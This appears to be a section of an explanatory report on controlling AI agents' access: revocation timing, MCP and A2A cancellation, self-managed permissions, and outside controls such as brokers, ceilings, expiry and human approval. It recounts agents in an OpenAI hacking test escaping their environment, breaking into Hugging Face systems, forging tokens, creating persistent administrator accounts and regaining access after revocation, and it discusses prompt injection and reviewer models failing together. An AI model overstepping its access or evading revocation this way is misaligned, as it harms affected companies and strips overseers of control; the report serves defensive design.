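An agent that makes 30 requests a minute using a chain of four one-minute tokens needs 120 lookups a minute if every token is checked at each request, or four renewals a minute if the tokens are renewed as they expire. If the same agent makes only one request an hour, it needs four lookups or 240 renewals an hour. The length of the chain affects both methods equally, so lookups need fewer messages only when an agent makes fewer than one request per token lifetime. Busy agents would need far fewer messages with renewal, but the user would have to accept a delay of up to a minute before a withdrawal takes effect.

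In a long chain, the delay can be longer. Suppose the user stops renewing Atlas's one-minute token, and just before it expires, Atlas issues a new one-minute token to the next agent. If each agent does the same, the fourth token in the chain can remain valid until almost four minutes after the user's last renewal. Services can limit the delay to one minute by refusing any token whose parent has expired.

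Long chains also take longer to check. If each lookup takes 20 milliseconds and the service makes them one after another, a chain of four tokens adds 80 milliseconds to a request. That hardly matters for an agent booking a flight, but it might for one that makes thousands of small requests.

Neither method stops work that a service has already accepted. If Skyway has reserved seats, the airline may keep holding them after Skyway's token stops working, just as the supplier in the earlier example kept the laptops reserved.

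### What MCP and A2A promise

Much of the communication agents use to delegate work follows either the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, or Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents send tasks to one another. Both standards let the sender request cancellation, but neither guarantees that the work will stop.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends that a server stop working on an ordinary request when the client cancels it, and send no response. The server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. Either way, the client may hear nothing more, so it can't tell from the silence whether the server stopped.

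The Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles longer jobs through *Tasks*, an extension that is still a draft. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task's status may still be "working" after the acknowledgement and may later change to "completed". A client that keeps checking the status can see this, but the extension allows clients to delete their records of a task as soon as they send the cancellation, and a client that does so may never learn that the work continued.

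The previous version, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), could be more misleading. It required the server to mark the task as cancelled before replying and to keep that status even if the work ran to completion. The 200 laptops could have been on their way while the purchase was still listed as cancelled.

*Airlock* (2026), a study of how to contain failures in groups of agents, quotes the Agent2Agent (A2A) standard as saying that an attempt to cancel a task may fail ("success is not guaranteed"). A2A also has no command to cancel all tasks at once, so an operator has to list them and cancel each one. Some work may still continue, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools. An agent that receives a task could pass part of it to a third agent without the operator knowing.

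Google Cloud's documentation for cancelling an A2A task tells developers to expect no more updates about the task, if the agent supports this. Developers could mistake the lack of updates for evidence that the work has ended.

Zhu and Wang defend the cautious wording of both standards. A remote job may already have passed the point where anyone can stop it, and a server can't unsend an email. But a cancellation receipt isn't reliable evidence that an agent's work has stopped. A company needs the final status of each task and, for anything important, a block at the service that would make the change.

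The software that runs agents rarely provides such a block. *Airlock* found that the frameworks it compared could check an action beforehand only inside the agent's own software, not where the action takes effect. One framework, CrewAI, had no stop command, only limits on time and number of steps. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that had already received a message carried on after a cancellation.

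According to Zhu and Wang, Khan's *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examined several frameworks and found work that continued after a cancellation or time limit, as well as actions that ran twice. Khan proposes a gate between the agents and their tools that can hold an action until a person decides on it, release it only once, and refuse further actions from a cancelled run. Training agents to stop when told doesn't remove the need for this gate, because an action by another agent working in parallel can still get through. The gate can't recall a job it has already released to a supplier's queue, so the queue needs its own block.

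## Agents that manage their own permissions

Khan's gate and PORTICO both keep decisions about access outside the agent. The alternative is to let an agent manage its own permissions by working out what a task needs, obtaining the access and giving it back afterwards. This would save administrators a lot of work, and it is possible wherever an agent's account is allowed to change roles or create links.

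### Four powers

Suppose a finance department's agent has to prepare accounts for an outside auditor. Managing its own permissions could involve any of these powers:

| Power | What the agent does | What it could do if an attacker manipulated it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks for a role that can open the accounts | Ask for too much, though someone else can refuse |
| Approve | Decides whether to grant a request, its own or another agent's | Grant whatever the attacker wants |
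| Edit the rules | Changes who may hold a role, for how long and with whose approval | Remove the limits on itself and on others |
| Clean up | Removes roles and deletes links when the work is finished | Leave access in place, or remove access that others need |

An agent that can only request access is in much the same position as an employee with an eligible role in Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, which doesn't let people approve their own requests. An agent that cleans up access only needs to remove roles, but if a system treats adding and removing roles as one permission, the agent can also give itself new ones.

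*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a valid credential doesn't prove that an action is authorized. The decision should depend on whose authority the agent is using and whether that person delegated this particular action. If the finance agent approves its own request, the approval record leads back only to the agent.

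### The case for letting the agent decide

People often manage agents' permissions badly. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad role for reading data because that is quick to set up. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, it adds permission to make changes without redesigning the role, and grants more than it meant to. Hardly anyone looks at the permissions again. An agent that managed its own access could request permission to make changes when it found something to fix, use it for two minutes and then give it up.

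This assumes that the agent can identify what its task needs. It often has more information than an administrator about its next step, because it has just read an error message or found that the figures it needs are in another folder. In the PORTICO tests, agents completed far more tasks when they could request extra access. But the owner wouldn't always allow the access that would help finish a task, and this matters most when the agent is stuck.

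An agent with an impossible task can always conclude that it needs more access. OpenAI found evidence of this when it investigated a break-in by its own agents in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents looked for help outside the test and used a shared internal service to leave messages for one another. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks they discussed.

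Self-management also assumes that the agent will return its access promptly, and we have less evidence about that. PORTICO cancelled its handles itself, so its results don't show whether the agents would have given them back. Perhaps the closest evidence comes from Santos-Grueiro's 18-task study, where only GPT reliably used the status tool to check its approval. An agent that rarely checks its permissions seems unlikely to return them reliably, although checking and returning are different actions.

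### Do agents stay within their access?

In the July incident, agents used many credentials that nobody had given them. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. While looking for solutions to their tasks, the agents left their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They also broke into four accounts on four publicly available services, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

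Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Most of the times below come from *Every credential was a read* (2026), a summary of the timeline by Delinea, which sells tools for managing credentials. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

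| Credential | When the agents found or used it | Time from then to their last action |
|---|---|---|
| 14 users' credentials, already exposed in a public dataset | 10 July | About 3 days |
| Database password with no expiry date | 11 July, 19:59 | 42 hours |
| Store of 136 keys | 11 July, between 20:23 and 21:32 | 41 to 42 hours |
| Key to the company's private network, from that store | 11 July, 21:23 | 41 hours |
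| Administrator credential shared by several groups of servers, from that store | 11 July, 22:43 | 39.5 hours |

The last column shows how long the agents had to use each credential, which may be less than the time it remained valid. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials by 16 July. The network key therefore worked for at most about five days after the agents first used it. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials OpenAI had found, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced.

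The agents obtained 24-hour tokens for internal accounts, so a token from the evening of 11 July would have expired before the intrusion ended. But they also took a signing key, which let them forge valid tokens until Hugging Face replaced it. According to Delinea's summary, the forged tokens were used to read only the agents' own private datasets, but OpenAI reports that one was used to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

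Hugging Face replaced every credential its infrastructure used, even on servers the agents had never reached. Delinea explains that when many systems share long-lived keys, an owner can't prove that a thief didn't reach a given system and has to assume the thief did.

The agents also gave themselves lasting access inside OpenAI. On 26 June, one of them used administrator access to create a permanent account in an internal software store. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials there on 5 July, but later agents regained access. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key left over from the earlier activity and used it to become administrators again. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

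These agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. The company later found that its usual software and instructions can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. Good instructions reduce the risk of a violation but don't eliminate it.

### Problems with self-management

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read. If that agent both requests and approves access, one planted sentence could make it do both.

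In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) propose judging a system by whether an agent can exceed its delegated authority even when an attacker controls everything the model writes. They built a system in which agents share one broad credential and the model's reasoning decides what is allowed. It failed against all four of their attacks, as expected, because nothing outside the model could refuse a request.

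Dantuluri and Sundi found that three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no built-in limits on what agents may do or delegate. MCP's authorization rules provide some of the necessary protection. The researchers tested only LangGraph and judged the others from their code or specifications.

A developer could have a second model approve the requests. OpenAI offers this in its coding agent, Codex, where the second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions and can block them or ask the user. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the July incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These were preliminary experiments on past events, so they don't show how the agents would have responded to a refusal.

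The benefit of having a second model review the agent's requests also depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose an attack deceives the agent 5% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, 0.5% of attacks succeed. If the reviewer is deceived every time the agent is, 5% succeed, the same as with no reviewer. Two copies of one model reading the same document are probably closer to the second case.

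Another problem is that the power to change permissions is a standing privilege. If an agent gives itself an administrator's role for ten minutes a day, it can do so at any time, and so can anyone who controls it. A list of active roles would usually omit the administrator's role, so the agent's account would look almost harmless. The power to add roles could also be temporary, but then something else would have to grant it, and that chain must end with a person or system outside the agent.

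Clean-up can fail without any attack. The agent may crash, reach its time limit or lose track of a link it created hours earlier. If it runs 50 tasks a day and fails to clean up after 2% of them, it leaves one unwanted grant a day, or 365 after a year. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism "becomes permanent access in practice". If the service ended each grant after eight hours, there would usually be no more than one unwanted grant active at a time.

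### Keeping the decision outside the agent

Microsoft recommends giving each agent a stable identity with a named human owner and a minimal everyday role. Only extra roles, tokens or approvals are time-limited, so nobody has to create a new identity for every task. When the work ends, the agent should automatically return to its everyday role. Microsoft also recommends that every service recheck permissions at each request, and that companies practise revoking an agent's access before they need to. The advice is sensible, but Microsoft gives no test results for it.

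A broker is a separate program between agents and their tools that decides whether to allow each action. Dantuluri and Sundi wrote one in about 160 lines of Python. A person grants the initial access. Whenever one agent delegates work to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that only the receiving agent can use. Revoking a token also disables every token derived from it.

The broker blocked the four attacks that had defeated the other system, as well as 11 attacks on its own design. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, an agent under an attacker's control could perform an average of 1.5 of the 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when it had a shared credential. The researchers acknowledge that the size of this reduction depends mostly on how small they made the tasks compared with the environment. They used invented actions and no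 live model, and their company sells a related product.

A decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. The greater burden is running and protecting the broker, which is another essential service. If it fails, the agents stop, and an intruder who takes it over may reach everything it controls access to. The shared administrator credential at Hugging Face belonged to an internal broker, and the agents used that credential to gain full control of two groups of servers within one second.

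A broker also can't tell why an agent requests an action. If the finance agent is allowed to email the auditor, planted instructions could still make it send the wrong figures.

A fixed ceiling is a limit on permissions that the agent can't raise, even if it can edit its own roles. AWS's service control policies are one example, and in Sonrai's tests they finally shut OFFENSAI's tool out of an account. At Hugging Face, according to Delinea, permission limits blocked 84 attempts to reach a credential store and server keys without anyone having to notice the attack first.

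Someone has to choose the ceiling, and legitimate work fails if it is too low. A ceiling on each permission can also miss the danger of combining permissions. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and code. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they allow actions that nobody approved as a whole. Surapani and colleagues list limiting combined access and enforcing permissions while an agent runs among the main unsolved problems.

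Under **narrowing-only delegation**, an agent can pass on some or all of its access but never add to it. The finance agent could let a helper read one spreadsheet, and the helper couldn't turn that into permission to edit the whole folder. If the helper needs a second spreadsheet, it has to ask for it, which takes time. The rule also does little if the first grant is too broad, because every agent may still receive more than it needs. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker enforces this rule, but neither MCP nor any of the three frameworks does so by default.

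If the service enforces expiry, access ends even when the agent crashes or fails to revoke it. GitHub's job tokens already work this way. The drawback is that someone has to guess how long the work will take, and a job that runs over may stop halfway. The agent must also be unable to issue its own tokens, or it can replace each one as it expires, as the agents could with Hugging Face's signing key.

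Tailscale, which makes the private network software Hugging Face used, suggests that workload identity could have reduced the risk there. With workload identity, a program proves where it is running and receives a short-lived credential, so there is no long-lived key to steal. This is the company's judgment after the event, not a test result.

Microsoft recommends extra human approval for serious actions such as deleting data, exporting it or changing privileges. The main danger is approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they start approving them out of habit.

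Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to read, so the approver spends 100 minutes a day on them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the approver would see a harmful one about every five days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones, and might miss it. If only five requests a day needed approval, the approver could spend two minutes on each and finish in ten minutes. But the agent would take the other 195 actions without a person looking at them, so the company has to choose carefully which actions need approval.

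A reviewing model like the one in Codex could help by sending people only the requests that look risky. The time this saves depends on how often the model flags harmless requests. Approval also delays work, especially at night, and a company that finds the delays too disruptive may be tempted to approve whole categories of requests in advance.

| Design | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outside broker | Another essential service to run and protect | Small prototype, with no live model |
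| Fixed ceiling | Blocks legitimate work if it is too low | In use, and effective in a test on AWS |
| Delegation that can only narrow | Agents have to go back for access they didn't expect to need | The same small prototype |
| Expiry enforced by the service | Long jobs may stop halfway | In wide use |
| Human approval for serious actions | Delay and approval fatigue | Microsoft recommends it but gives no test results |

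### Fifteen minutes in the finance department

Suppose the finance agent can change its own roles. At 09:00 it gives itself a role that can open and share the accounts. At 09:05 it sends the auditor a spreadsheet link that is valid for 30 days. At 09:10 it gets a fresh one-hour token and starts a job that will copy new invoices into a shared folder every night. At 09:15 it removes the role.

An administrator who checks the agent's roles at 09:16 will find nothing unusual. But several things may remain:

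| What remains | How long it lasts | What ends or prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's power to add the role again | Until someone removes it | Giving that power to a broker, or a ceiling that excludes the role |
| The token from 09:10, if services read the role from it | Until 10:10 | Expiry enforced by the service |
| The auditor's link | 30 days | A shorter maximum lifetime, enforced by the storage service |
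| The nightly job, if it has its own credential | Until someone stops it | A separate grant that expires, checked by the service each night |
| Copies of the spreadsheet and invoices | Indefinitely | Nothing ends this, but human approval could have prevented the sharing |

In some systems, a link can be tied to its creator's permissions, so removing the role may also disable the link. The link may then stop working ten minutes after the auditor receives it, and by removing the role so soon, the agent will have spoiled the work it was meant to finish.

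The morning goes differently when the designs that control access from outside the agent are combined. At 09:00 the agent asks the broker for access to one spreadsheet, and the broker grants it for 15 minutes. At 09:05 the agent asks to share the file outside the company. Someone in finance checks the file and recipient before approving the request, and the storage service limits the link to one day. At 09:10 the broker gives the nightly job its own grant, which covers only the invoices and lasts a week. The agent crashes at 09:12, but its access to the spreadsheet still ends at 09:15.

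The link still works until the next morning, and the auditor can keep a copy of the spreadsheet. Finance has been interrupted once, and the nightly job will stop after a week unless someone renews its grant.
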